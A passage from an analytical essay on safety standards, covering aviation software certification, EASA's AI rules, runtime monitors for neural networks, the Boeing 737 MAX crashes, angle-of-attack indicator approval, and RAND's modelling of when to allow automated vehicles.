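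The industry also learns from its accidents. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had cracked the metal at the corners of the windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. These lessons usually apply to a specific design, so they remain useful only if the design stays much the same.

Downer gives the example of Concorde, whose wings, materials, speed and cruising height were all new to airliners. By Downer's count it made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, a far worse rate than that of ordinary jets. Regulators had approved it under the same programme that produced the one-in-a-billion limit. But one crash is weak evidence, consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million, and one in 2 million would not have been unusual for an airliner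 of the time.

#### Whether the rigour or the experience does the work

Rushby offers another explanation for software, based on an idea of Littlewood and Strigini's. A program without any dangerous faults never fails dangerously, however long it runs. The chance of a failure is therefore at most

*P*(the program is imperfect) × *P*(it fails, if it is imperfect).

Careful development can reduce the chance that a program is imperfect, and testing can reduce the estimate of how often an imperfect one would fail. If engineers believed that a Level A program had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, and tests showed that an imperfect one would fail less than once in 1,000 hours, the combined rate would be less than one failure in 10 million hours. Rushby thinks the industry may be achieving something like this, or that the development process alone may be good enough for one failure in a billion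 hours, but doesn't know which.

If careful development makes aircraft software safe, an AI company could adopt similar methods now, at some expense, but if the safety comes from long experience, the company would have to wait. Downer's account fits aircraft as a whole better, because careful testing had missed the Comet's flaw. It fits software less well. Rushby estimated that the amount of software in aircraft doubles every two years, so much of it is always new, yet by 2011 only one accident was probably due to software. This suggests that rigour contributes something, although there had also been several serious incidents.

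### Models replaced every few months

AI developers gather experience much faster than aircraft makers. A chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day handles 9 billion in three months. If it made no dangerous errors in that time, the 3/*n* rule would put its error rate below one in 3 billion requests.

The first difficulty is that errors may go unnoticed. Everyone notices a plane crash, but a person who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug may never learn that it was wrong. If users discover and report only one dangerous error in 1,000, the bound supported by a record with no reports weakens a thousandfold, to one in 3 million.

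The developer may also have replaced the model by the time its record is long enough to be useful. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a single correction to a program can introduce a new fault of unlimited severity, and that engineers can rule this out only by running the corrected program for a long time. Retraining can change a model's behaviour everywhere at once. For example, anyone relying on the record of its predecessors would have misjudged GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI withdrew.

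The same problem affects robotaxis. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, and installs a major software update every three months. Each version drives about 37 million miles. If there were no deaths in those miles, the company could conclude only that the death rate was below about eight per 100 million miles, a limit more than six times the US average. To combine the records of all its versions, the company has to argue that the updates changed nothing important. That argument relies on Downer's stable design, and is reasonable for a corrected map but weak for a retrained vision system.

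People also use each new model differently, and a program's reliability depends on where it runs. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. People give a more capable model harder and riskier tasks, so they may use it outside the conditions that produced the old record, even if the model itself is no worse.

Companies could imitate the aircraft makers by keeping one model in high-stakes use for years, correcting known faults and trying newer models on low-stakes work first, much as new designs were used in military aircraft before airliners. A hospital might prefer an older model whose weaknesses its doctors know. But the newer model may make fewer mistakes, in which case the delay harms patients, and attackers also have longer to study the old one. The approach also does not help with Russell's concern about losing control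 of AI, because it relies on surviving failures and learning from them.

### Aviation's rules for systems that learn

Aviation regulators now have to deal with neural networks too. DO-178 works by tracing code back to requirements, but training sets the millions of numbers in a neural network from examples, and nobody writes a requirement for each one.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules to fill this gap. On 10 November 2025, it responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal as the first comprehensive attempt at a regulatory framework for AI across aviation. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, the proposal covers systems that learn from data and prepares for AI that assists people or works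 in a team with them. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper on AI for comment until 12 August. The draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human operator may be remote or absent.

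In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur in September, EASA (2026) insisted that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It said developers should define the conditions in which a system will work, explain how they selected and labelled its training data, test how it copes with unusual inputs and monitor it in service. The paper doesn't list the second proposal among EASA's recent work, and it gives no failure rate that a learned model must meet. EASA is extending the approach of DO-178, which relies on rigour rather than on a probability that nobody can demonstrate.

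#### Looking inside a landing system

A test on a fixed set of images can't show whether a neural network has learned the right things. A network that finds runways might rely on their markings, or on the tint of its simulated training images, and score well either way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) examines the network's internal workings to try to tell which it relies on.

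The Stanford University researchers trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway in a picture taken during the approach. An aircraft could use the corners to calculate its position. The network divides each picture into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers used an algorithm to break these descriptions down into 512 recurring patterns, with at most eight in any patch, and still accounted for over 90% of the variation.

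The researchers then sorted the patterns into content and style. The pictures came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps, which show the same kind of scene in different visual styles. The researchers classed a pattern as content if it appeared about equally often in all four sources, and as style if it appeared mainly in one or two. They split the patterns at the midpoint, so half fell into each class. The content patterns they inspected responded to things like runway markings, edges and the horizon, while the style patterns responded to textures and simulator artefacts.

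Finally, they calculated how much the network's answers depended on each class. Content accounted for 82% and style for 18%. The researchers describe this as "almost all", which overstates it. They had also trained a second network that, unlike the first, was not pretrained on other images. Its errors were much larger, averaging 7.4 pixels against 4.4, but its content score was 80%, so the score can't be used to tell which network is better.

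Neither network is close to ready for use. Valentin and colleagues say that an error of more than two pixels can throw the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The better network's median error was 1.9 pixels, so in half of the test pictures its error was close to two pixels or more.

The researchers also built a monitor that looks for 34 of the patterns and rejects the network's answer if it finds too few. They tested it on pictures cropped either to include the runway or to leave out all four of its corners. Given one picture of each kind, the monitor rated the one with the runway higher 96% of the time. The result is promising, but the test was easy, because a missing runway is a more obvious fault than a slightly misplaced one. The researchers acknowledge that if all four sources shared a quirk, such as clear skies, their method would wrongly treat it as content. Such a method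 could expose a network that relies on the wrong clues, but it can't show how often a sound network fails.

### Safety nets around neural networks

If engineers can't prove that a network is reliable enough, they can limit the harm it does when it fails. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the surroundings so that nobody's life depends on near-perfect software. British guidelines for nuclear power at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower risk had to have separate protection. Rushby notes that aircraft makers may similarly be able to replace a Level A system with a Level C system and a Level A monitor.

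For a landing system, the monitor could be a short conventional program that compares the network's estimate with the aircraft's other instruments. If they disagree, the monitor alerts the pilots to break off the landing and go around. EASA applies the same logic to the AI tools that companies use in their work. These tools may not need approval if someone fully and independently checks their output.

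Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of the network and the monitor, because the conditions that cause one to fail may also cause the other to fail. Rushby and Littlewood instead multiply the network's failure rate by the probability that the monitor contains any dangerous fault. This multiplication is sound because whether the monitor contains such a fault doesn't depend on operating conditions.

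Suppose the network makes a dangerous error in at most one landing in 10,000, which engineers could establish with 30,000 error-free test landings. If experts give the short program that monitors it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the combined risk is at most one dangerous error in 10 million landings. The 1 in 1,000 figure is a judgement, not a measurement. The monitor is probably perfect, but if it isn't, every aircraft in the fleet has the same fault and the risk could be as high as one in 10,000. A monitor can also do exactly what its designers specified and still be unsafe. Rushby traces the software problems in aircraft to flawed requirements, which careful programming doesn't correct.

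Protective systems that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a flight control program receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to show a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that receives one input a month, and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, would need 16 days. Testing an emergency shut-off might take a similar time, if the tests resemble real emergencies and someone knows the right response to each.

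Safety nets need a safe fallback. A pilot can abandon a landing and go around, but a system that flies without a pilot has fewer options. Driverless cars can stop, but Waymo's blocked junctions in San Francisco when many of them stopped at once. False alarms are also a drawback. If the landing monitor wrongly rejected 1% of good landings and the network made a dangerous error in one in 10,000, pilots would make about 100 unnecessary go-arounds for each necessary one.

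A backup monitor is harder to build for a general-purpose model. A short program can compare a position with an altimeter reading, but it can't check whether medical advice is correct or whether code contains a hidden flaw. Developers therefore often use a second AI model as the monitor. The second model's reliability is as hard to prove as the first's, and nobody can claim a high probability that it is perfect, so the calculation that works for a short program doesn't apply.

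## What strict certification has done to aircraft

Aviation has worked to a near-perfection standard for longer than almost any other industry, and flying has become far safer in that time. MIT News' *Study* describes research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra on passenger deaths worldwide. One passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, which made flying about 39 times as safe.

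Airline safety has kept improving. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) finds that the fatal accident rate for large jets was 60% lower in the last decade than in the one before. Single-year figures are a poor guide to the trend. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, recorded ten fatal accidents on scheduled flights in 2024 and four in 2025, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

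### How much certification contributed

Certification deals with an aircraft's design, but airlines also improved their training and maintenance over the same decades, and investigators published the causes of accidents for others to learn from. Barnett credits technology, training and rigorous work by regulators and investigators, but the study measured the trend and didn't test its causes.

The best evidence that design matters comes from comparing generations of jets. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides them into four. The third, from 1980, brought electronic displays and better warnings of high ground, and crashes in which a working aircraft flew into the ground were 87% rarer than in the second. The fourth, from 1988, has electronic flight controls that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, and crashes from loss of control were 91% rarer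 than in the third. Over the past ten years, third-generation jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.04 for fourth-generation jets.

Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its own aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights. Its figures leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, the deadliest of that year, because investigators had not settled the cause. Including it would not change the ranking. But newer jets tend to belong to richer airlines, which can spend more on training and maintenance.

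A jet has the same certified design whether it flies from Lagos or Tokyo, so differences in safety between its operators show how much depends on things other than the design.

| Comparison | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Second-generation jets and third-generation jets | fatal accidents per flight | 8 |
| Third-generation jets and fourth-generation jets | fatal accidents per flight | 3.5 |
| Airlines without IATA's safety audit and airlines with it | all accidents per flight | 2.6 |
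| Jets of African airlines and jets of North Asian airlines | all accidents per flight | 38 |
| Countries with the worst safety records and those with the best | deaths per boarding | 36.5 |

The last two ratios compare extremes, and Barnett sorted countries by their safety records before comparing them, which exaggerates the gap. African airlines also have only about three jet accidents a year. Even so, the differences between operators are too large for aircraft design to explain.

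The United States provides similar evidence. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, and credits a joint programme in which government and industry look for common causes of accidents and agree on remedies. Airliners typically fly for 20 to 30 years, so new designs can't have replaced enough of the fleet in one decade to account for most of that fall.

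*Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) cites a US government review of major accidents between 1982 and 1991. Of the 120 with a known cause, 12.5% came from a failure of the aircraft's design or systems and 71.7% from human error. In the 1970s, regulators had attributed a tenth of accidents to aircraft systems. If the two figures are comparable, the share due to design barely changed while flying became much safer, so aircraft failures and human errors must have become rarer at about the same pace. An AI company that copied aviation's certification without its training, inspections and investigations would leave out much of what made flying safe.

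Aviation doesn't always follow its own good practice either. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 as international rules require, and only 19% in Africa.

### A $500 instrument for $5,000

Critics of strict certification have a stronger case in small aircraft. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots of small aircraft learn to avoid stalls by watching their airspeed, but a wing can stall at any speed. An angle-of-attack indicator shows directly how close the wing is to stalling. The pilots' association AOPA, in *FAA streamlines AOA approval*, reports that loss of control, often through a stall, was a cause of 40% of fatal accidents in small aircraft from 2001 to 2010. Few of these aircraft had an indicator, although indicators were common in military aircraft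 and airliners.

Cost was one reason. Avionics Today (2014) reported an estimate by Greg Bowles of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association that installing an indicator cost about $500 without certification paperwork, while the paperwork brought long delays and raised the cost to $5,000 or more. Bowles spoke for companies that stood to gain from cheaper approval, but owners of home-built "experimental" aircraft, which need no design certification, had been fitting low-cost indicators for years.

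Whether the extra $4,500 leads to more deaths depends on how well the device works. Suppose a small aircraft flies 100 hours a year for 20 years and has one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, which is close to the US average. It has a 2% chance of a fatal accident and a 0.8% chance of one that involves loss of control. If an indicator would prevent one in ten of these loss-of-control accidents, preventing one would take 1,250 indicators, which would cost $625,000 at the lower price and $6.25 million at the higher one. Both are good value by the standards of the US Department of Transportation, which values preventing a death at more than $13 million. If an indicator would prevent only one in 50, the costs would be about $3 million and $31 million, and the certified version would not be worth its price even if each accident killed two people.

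#### The simplified approval of 2014

In February 2014 the FAA removed most of the paperwork for approving optional angle of attack indicators. Under its *Approval of Non-Required Angle of Attack (AoA) Indicator Systems* (2014), a manufacturer declares that its indicator meets an industry standard and that the company controls production quality. The agency can accept the declaration without an audit.

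In return, the FAA limited the harm a faulty indicator could do. The device may draw electrical power from the aircraft but can't connect to any certified system. It can't replace or contradict the existing stall warning, and it must have a label warning pilots not to use it as a primary instrument. The simplified route isn't available for airliners. This approach is close to the third position, because the FAA asked for less evidence only where a failure would matter less.

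Manufacturers responded quickly, introducing four new systems at an air show that July, according to the *Angle of Attack Indicator Update* (2017) from the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee, a government-industry group. The update also describes two studies of pilots using the indicators. At the University of North Dakota, pilots with an indicator lowered the nose about 0.7 degrees more on the final turn before landing, which leaves a wider margin before a stall. The other study found that approaches became steadier as pilots received more training and information. But the indicators did not help in simulated engine failures, and at one university, pilots who had the display without any training flew less steadily than the others. A cheap safety device can therefore do little good, or even some harm, if pilots aren't trained to use it.

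It is harder to tell how many pilots bought an angle-of-attack indicator. In 2017 the committee had no installation numbers. A summary of Flying's *AOA* says, without giving figures, that retrofits have declined because the devices get less publicity and few instructors have adopted them, so price was evidently not the only obstacle. The FAA recommended in December 2024 that every aeroplane have one, as Sclair (2025) reported in *FAA recommends AOA for all aircraft*. An FAA article republished by EASA, the European regulator, as *FAA Safety Briefing Making Flying Safer with Angle of Attack Indicators* (2026) says most newer aircraft come with an indicator or offer one, but many older aircraft would need a retrofit.

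The accident figures are inconclusive. Air & Space Magazine's *This Little Device Could Save Pilots’ Lives* quotes US accident investigators as blaming loss of control for 46% of fatal small-aircraft crashes, but they and the pilots' association may have counted differently, so the two percentages don't show a trend. Even a clear fall in these crashes would be hard to attribute to the indicators, since pilots also gained better training, weather information and autopilots. The new products show that certification costs had been keeping useful equipment off the market, but not how many people died as a result.

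Home-built aircraft are a reason for caution about loosening certification much further. They had cheap indicators long before certified aircraft did, but a 2012 study by the US National Transportation Safety Board found that they made up nearly 10% of small aircraft and had about 21% of the fatal accidents. Amateur construction and test flights of unfamiliar designs explain some of the difference, and certification is meant to prevent those problems.

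#### Simpler rules for whole aircraft

In 2016 the FAA extended the simplified approval to other optional safety equipment. Bergqvist's *New FAA Policy Encourages the Use of Safety Equipment* lists traffic and terrain warnings, fire extinguishers and some autopilots as eligible if a failure would have only minor effects.

The agency then rewrote Part 23, its design rules for small aeroplanes. The old rules specified how to build an aircraft in such detail that they could not keep up with technology. In AOPA's *Expediting the process*, Ric Peri of the Aircraft Electronics Association says a new rule took an average of five years, by which time the device it was written for might be obsolete. An industry standard took an average of 19 months, and a revision six months at most. The new Part 23, which took effect in August 2017, sets out what an aircraft must achieve and lets manufacturers show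 compliance by following standards the FAA has accepted. According to FAA's *Regulatory Roadblock Reduction*, it covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and weighing up to 19,000 pounds.

In July 2025 the FAA finished reforming its light-sport aircraft rules, dropping the 1,320-pound weight limit and opening the simpler approval to faster aeroplanes with up to four seats. They must still have a low stalling speed, which makes a crash landing easier to survive. FAASTeam's *ASCEND 2026* (2026), a flyer from the FAA's safety outreach team, says all new training aircraft built under the rule will have angle-of-attack indicators. Manufacturers could not use the new approval until July 2026, so the aircraft have no accident record yet.

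These reforms do not replace the aircraft already flying. The typical single-engine aeroplane in the United States is more than 40 years old, and designs certified in the 1950s are still in production. Strict rules for new designs had made old designs more attractive to manufacturers, who could keep building them without meeting most of the newer requirements. The same incentive affected one of the world's best-selling airliners.

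### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2011 Airbus was winning large orders for a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. American rules let a manufacturer certify a modified aircraft by amending the original approval. Changed parts generally have to meet current rules, but the rest can stay under older ones, and the manufacturer can ask for exceptions where compliance would be impractical. Boeing obtained an exception for the system that alerts pilots to faults, after arguing that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion.

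Airlines also wanted a familiar aircraft, because they would save the cost of simulator sessions if pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX after a short computer course. Boeing made this a selling point. In 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

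#### Software to make a new aircraft feel old

The 737 MAX's new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, they produced extra lift that made the nose easier to pull up than the rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS also made the MAX handle more like its predecessor, which helped Boeing argue that pilots needed no simulator training.

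The first version of MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors detected both a high angle of attack and strong acceleration. In 2016, after flight tests revealed poor handling near a low-speed stall, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and let the software move the tail about four times as far, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS, which could act again each time the pilots corrected it.

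The FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but Boeing's engineers did not apply this rule to MCAS because they classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. They assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the outcome catastrophic. House investigators found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result.

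#### What the FAA did not know

According to minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. In March 2016 Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the MAX, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff responsible for training agreed, believing that MCAS worked only at high speeds. That November Forkner saw it operate at low speed in a simulator and messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Boeing did not correct the record. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 and did not require simulator training.

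The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the staff who set training requirements did not. Boeing learned in 2017 that a warning for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

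#### The crashes

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots kept pulling the nose back up until they lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 people.

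The two MAX crashes killed 346 people. The plane had made roughly half a million flights, so its rate was about four fatal crashes per million. That is nearly 30 times the rate Airbus gives for third-generation jets, a group that includes the MAX. A rate based on two crashes is very uncertain, but both had the same cause.

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and it did not return to service in the United States until late 2020. In its directive on the redesigned aircraft, the FAA attributed the danger to a single falsely high sensor reading, which could make the aircraft repeatedly push its nose down. The FAA required new flight-control software, wiring changes and a sensor test. The new software compares both sensors and no longer overpowers the pilots. The FAA also made simulator training compulsory.

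#### Who checks the manufacturer

The FAA never had enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, and Congress has allowed it to delegate work since the 1920s. For decades it appointed experienced engineers at the manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. Downer argues that more staff would not have solved the problem, because judging a complex system takes hands-on knowledge that only its builders have. The FAA therefore decides which engineers to trust and lets them make many of the judgements about the aircraft.

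Between 1980 and 1992, the number of these designated engineers per FAA certification employee rose from about three to 11, and to more than 30 in some of the most complex fields. The FAA delegated almost all the work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its own staff did not understand the system well enough to say how to test it. FAA staff delegated the most work on the newest technology, where experience from earlier aircraft is least useful.

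From 2009, a broader authorisation let Boeing select the engineers who acted for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. In a 2016 company survey that House investigators obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. On the MAX, the FAA at first delegated about a third of the plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, and almost nine in ten by late 2016.

#### Too strict, or too weakly checked

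Critics can argue that strict rules encouraged Boeing to stretch an old design. A new aircraft would have had to meet every current requirement, and mandatory simulator training would have cost Boeing sales. The training rule also worked like the fixed penalty in the earlier example. A small difference from the older 737 cost airlines almost nothing in training, but a slightly larger one could require simulator sessions for thousands of pilots. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to keep the MAX's differences just below that threshold, or to make them appear to be below it.

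But certification was only one reason to update an old design. Whatever the regulator requires, a new airliner costs many billions of dollars to develop and takes years longer, and Boeing was already losing orders. Airbus had much the same incentives when it put new engines on the A320, and that aircraft did not suffer similar crashes. Updating an old design isn't inherently dangerous, and Downer credits such gradual change with much of aviation's reliability. But MCAS was a more substantial change than it appeared to be. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer says regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications but can never perfectly define a light modification.

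The other reading is that the rule was sound but weak checking let a bad design pass. If Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Boeing's classification depended on an untested assumption about pilots, and the FAA's engineers could not properly challenge that classification without knowing what the software did. This reading explains the crashes better because, although strict rules gave Boeing a motive, independent engineers with the full facts could probably have stopped the design. Boeing also badly misjudged its own interests, because the grounding cost it more than $20 billion, far more than it could have saved on training.

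#### The reforms and the criminal case

Congress took the second view in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which left the amended-approval route open but tightened the checks. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual engineers who act for it, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Before delegating checks on new safety-critical features, the agency must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2024 the FAA also changed its rules for airliner safety assessments to make them "more comprehensive and consistent" (*System Safety Assessments*, 2024).

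Older designs kept some of their exemptions from newer rules. The 2020 Act required a modern alerting system in every airliner certified more than two years after it passed. Two more versions of the MAX were not certified in time, and Congress exempted them in 2022 on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet.

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and $243.6 million of it a criminal fine. Prosecutors promised to drop the charge after three years if the company improved its compliance. They charged only one person, Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022 after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the software change.

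Two days before the three-year agreement ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. In one respect, Downer found this more worrying than the usual airliner failures, which tend to come from things nobody had thought to test. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, but a judge rejected the deal.

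In May 2025 the Justice Department chose not to prosecute after all. Boeing agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families of the dead and $455 million for safety and compliance. Many of the families objected. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers, but that the court had no authority to block it.

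## What strict rules for automated vehicles save and cost

When companies first wanted to carry passengers in automated vehicles, regulators had no record of older models to judge them by, as they partly do with new airliners, so they had to choose a safety standard without knowing its consequences. A strict standard would keep human drivers on the road for longer, while a loose one would allow less safe vehicles, whose crashes could turn the public against better ones. In 2017 two researchers at RAND estimated how many lives depended on the choice.

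### The RAND model

*The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares three rules, which would let Americans buy automated vehicles once the cars were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The report says some people might consider cars at the two higher levels nearly perfect, but aviation's standard is much stricter. On US roads, a 90% improvement would still leave about 40 times as many deaths as a limit of one death per billion hours of driving would allow.

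At its core, the calculation is simple. In any year,

lives saved = *D* × *m* × *r*,

where *D* is the number of road deaths there would be without automated vehicles, *m* is the share of miles they drive and *r* is their safety advantage. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, leave the user to decide how these change. The user enters how fast travel grows, how much human-driven cars improve, how soon and how widely people adopt automated ones, and whether these lead people to travel more. Other inputs cover how safe the new cars are at first and later, and whether cars already sold can receive the improvements.

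Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. The 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all of them over 15 years and in all of them over 30. They estimate savings as high as hundreds of thousands of lives in the short term and, in many cases, more than half a million in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) summarizes the savings more modestly, as thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

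The researchers chose the 500 scenarios, and nobody knows how likely each one is, so a result that holds in all of them is not conclusive. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said this had no influence on the report.

#### Where the saved lives come from

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail.

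| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety advantage at first | 10% | nearly perfect |
| Safety advantage reaches about 90% | 2035 | at release |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | after 40 years | after 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A rough calculation gives almost the same ratio. If road deaths would otherwise stay at 40,000 a year, and adoption and safety both rise linearly, early release saves about 840,000 lives by 2070 and late release about 430,000. RAND's totals are higher because Americans drive more over time in its scenarios.

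Only about 57,000 of those 840,000 lives would be saved in the first 15 years, when the cars are still improving. Most of the benefit of an early release comes from starting adoption sooner. By 2040, when the late cars first go on sale, the early ones already drive 40% of all miles. If regulators waited until 2035, the cars reached 90% anyway, and buyers then caught up at once, only the 57,000 lives would be lost by waiting. Private buyers couldn't catch up that fast, since people keep cars for many years, but a robotaxi company with enough money might expand much faster than the buyers in RAND's model do.

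The model's other important assumption is that the software improves only by driving in the real world, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Autonomous Vehicles Save Lives, But Barriers Still Abound*. *The Enemy of Good* acknowledges that waiting might cause few deaths if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but calls such improvement implausible.

Something close to it has since happened. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a single year, and the company reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the cars drove only in parts of five cities, whereas RAND was considering cars that people could buy and drive anywhere. Waymo also started carrying passengers on a small scale before its cars were nearly perfect, then expanded gradually and learned along the way. Comparing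 only early and late mass sales leaves out this option.

Waymo's figures also suggest that its cars improved with use. A worked example on its safety page uses an earlier total of 34 airbag-triggering crashes in 71 million miles. By June 2026, the total was about 80 in 271 million miles, so the rate over the later 200 million miles was about half the earlier one. New cities and changes in method may explain part of the fall.

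RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility that even automated vehicles slightly worse than human drivers might save lives in the long run if they learn by driving. It also warned that a rule of "at least as good" as humans might lead manufacturers to make cars only as safe as the rule requires. The less safe the early cars are, the more easily extra travel can cancel their benefit. Litman's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality* (2018) points out that if automated vehicles crash 10% less often per mile but increase travel by 12%, total crashes rise slightly (0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008). At Waymo's reported injury crash rate, the cars would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced before total injury crashes rose.

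### The price of a backlash

Crashes in the RAND model never change what regulators or the public do, though a user could imitate a backlash by entering slower adoption. In TTNews' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, however, Groves warns that if people are not ready for the first deaths, the technology could "get put on ice for 20 years". Kalra told RAND that the right answer probably lies between cars that are just better than average and cars that are nearly perfect, so the report's advice is more cautious than the model's results alone would suggest.

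A hypothetical example helps show how large the risk of a backlash would have to be to justify waiting for safer cars. Suppose that 40,000 people a year die on the roads and that automated vehicles drive 10% of the miles. Human drivers would cause 4,000 deaths a year over those miles. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 80% safer would save 3,200. Regulators can allow the 10% safer cars now or wait three years for the 80% safer ones.

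Releasing the weaker cars now saves 1,200 lives. But if their crashes provoke a backlash that delays the better cars by five years, the delay costs 16,000 lives. The early release is a net loss if it adds more than 1,200 / 16,000, or 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of that backlash. In general, the break-even probability is

*p* = (*h* × *r*<sub>early</sub>) / (*d* × *r*<sub>late</sub>),

where *h* is the head start in years, *d* is the delay that a backlash would cause, and the two values of *r* are the safety advantages. The number of road deaths and the share of miles cancel out.

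| Safety advantage of the cars released early | Lives saved by a three-year head start | Break-even for a 5-year delay | Break-even for a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,200 | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 4,800 | 30% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 9,600 | 60% | 15% |

The bottom row describes cars that are already as good as the ones regulators are waiting for, so waiting produces only more evidence. The risk of a backlash is a weak reason to hold these cars back. It is a much stronger reason to hold back cars that barely beat human drivers, especially if Groves's 20 years is realistic.

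Learning from the weaker cars makes early release more attractive. If it made the better cars available a year sooner, the early release would save 4,000 lives instead of 1,200, and the break-even for a five-year delay would rise to 25%.

Waiting may not prevent a backlash either. In the example, the weaker cars would be involved in 3,600 deaths a year, or about ten a day, and the better ones in about two a day. If the public would reject cars involved in two deaths a day, it would reject the better cars too. The risk of a backlash therefore counts against an early release only to the extent that releasing weaker cars increases it.

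Nobody has a good estimate of that extra risk. So far, reactions to serious crashes have mostly affected the company responsible. Uber halted its road tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, but Waymo kept expanding. The fleets were small, so this is weak evidence about how people would react to several deaths a day.

### Waymo's record on city streets

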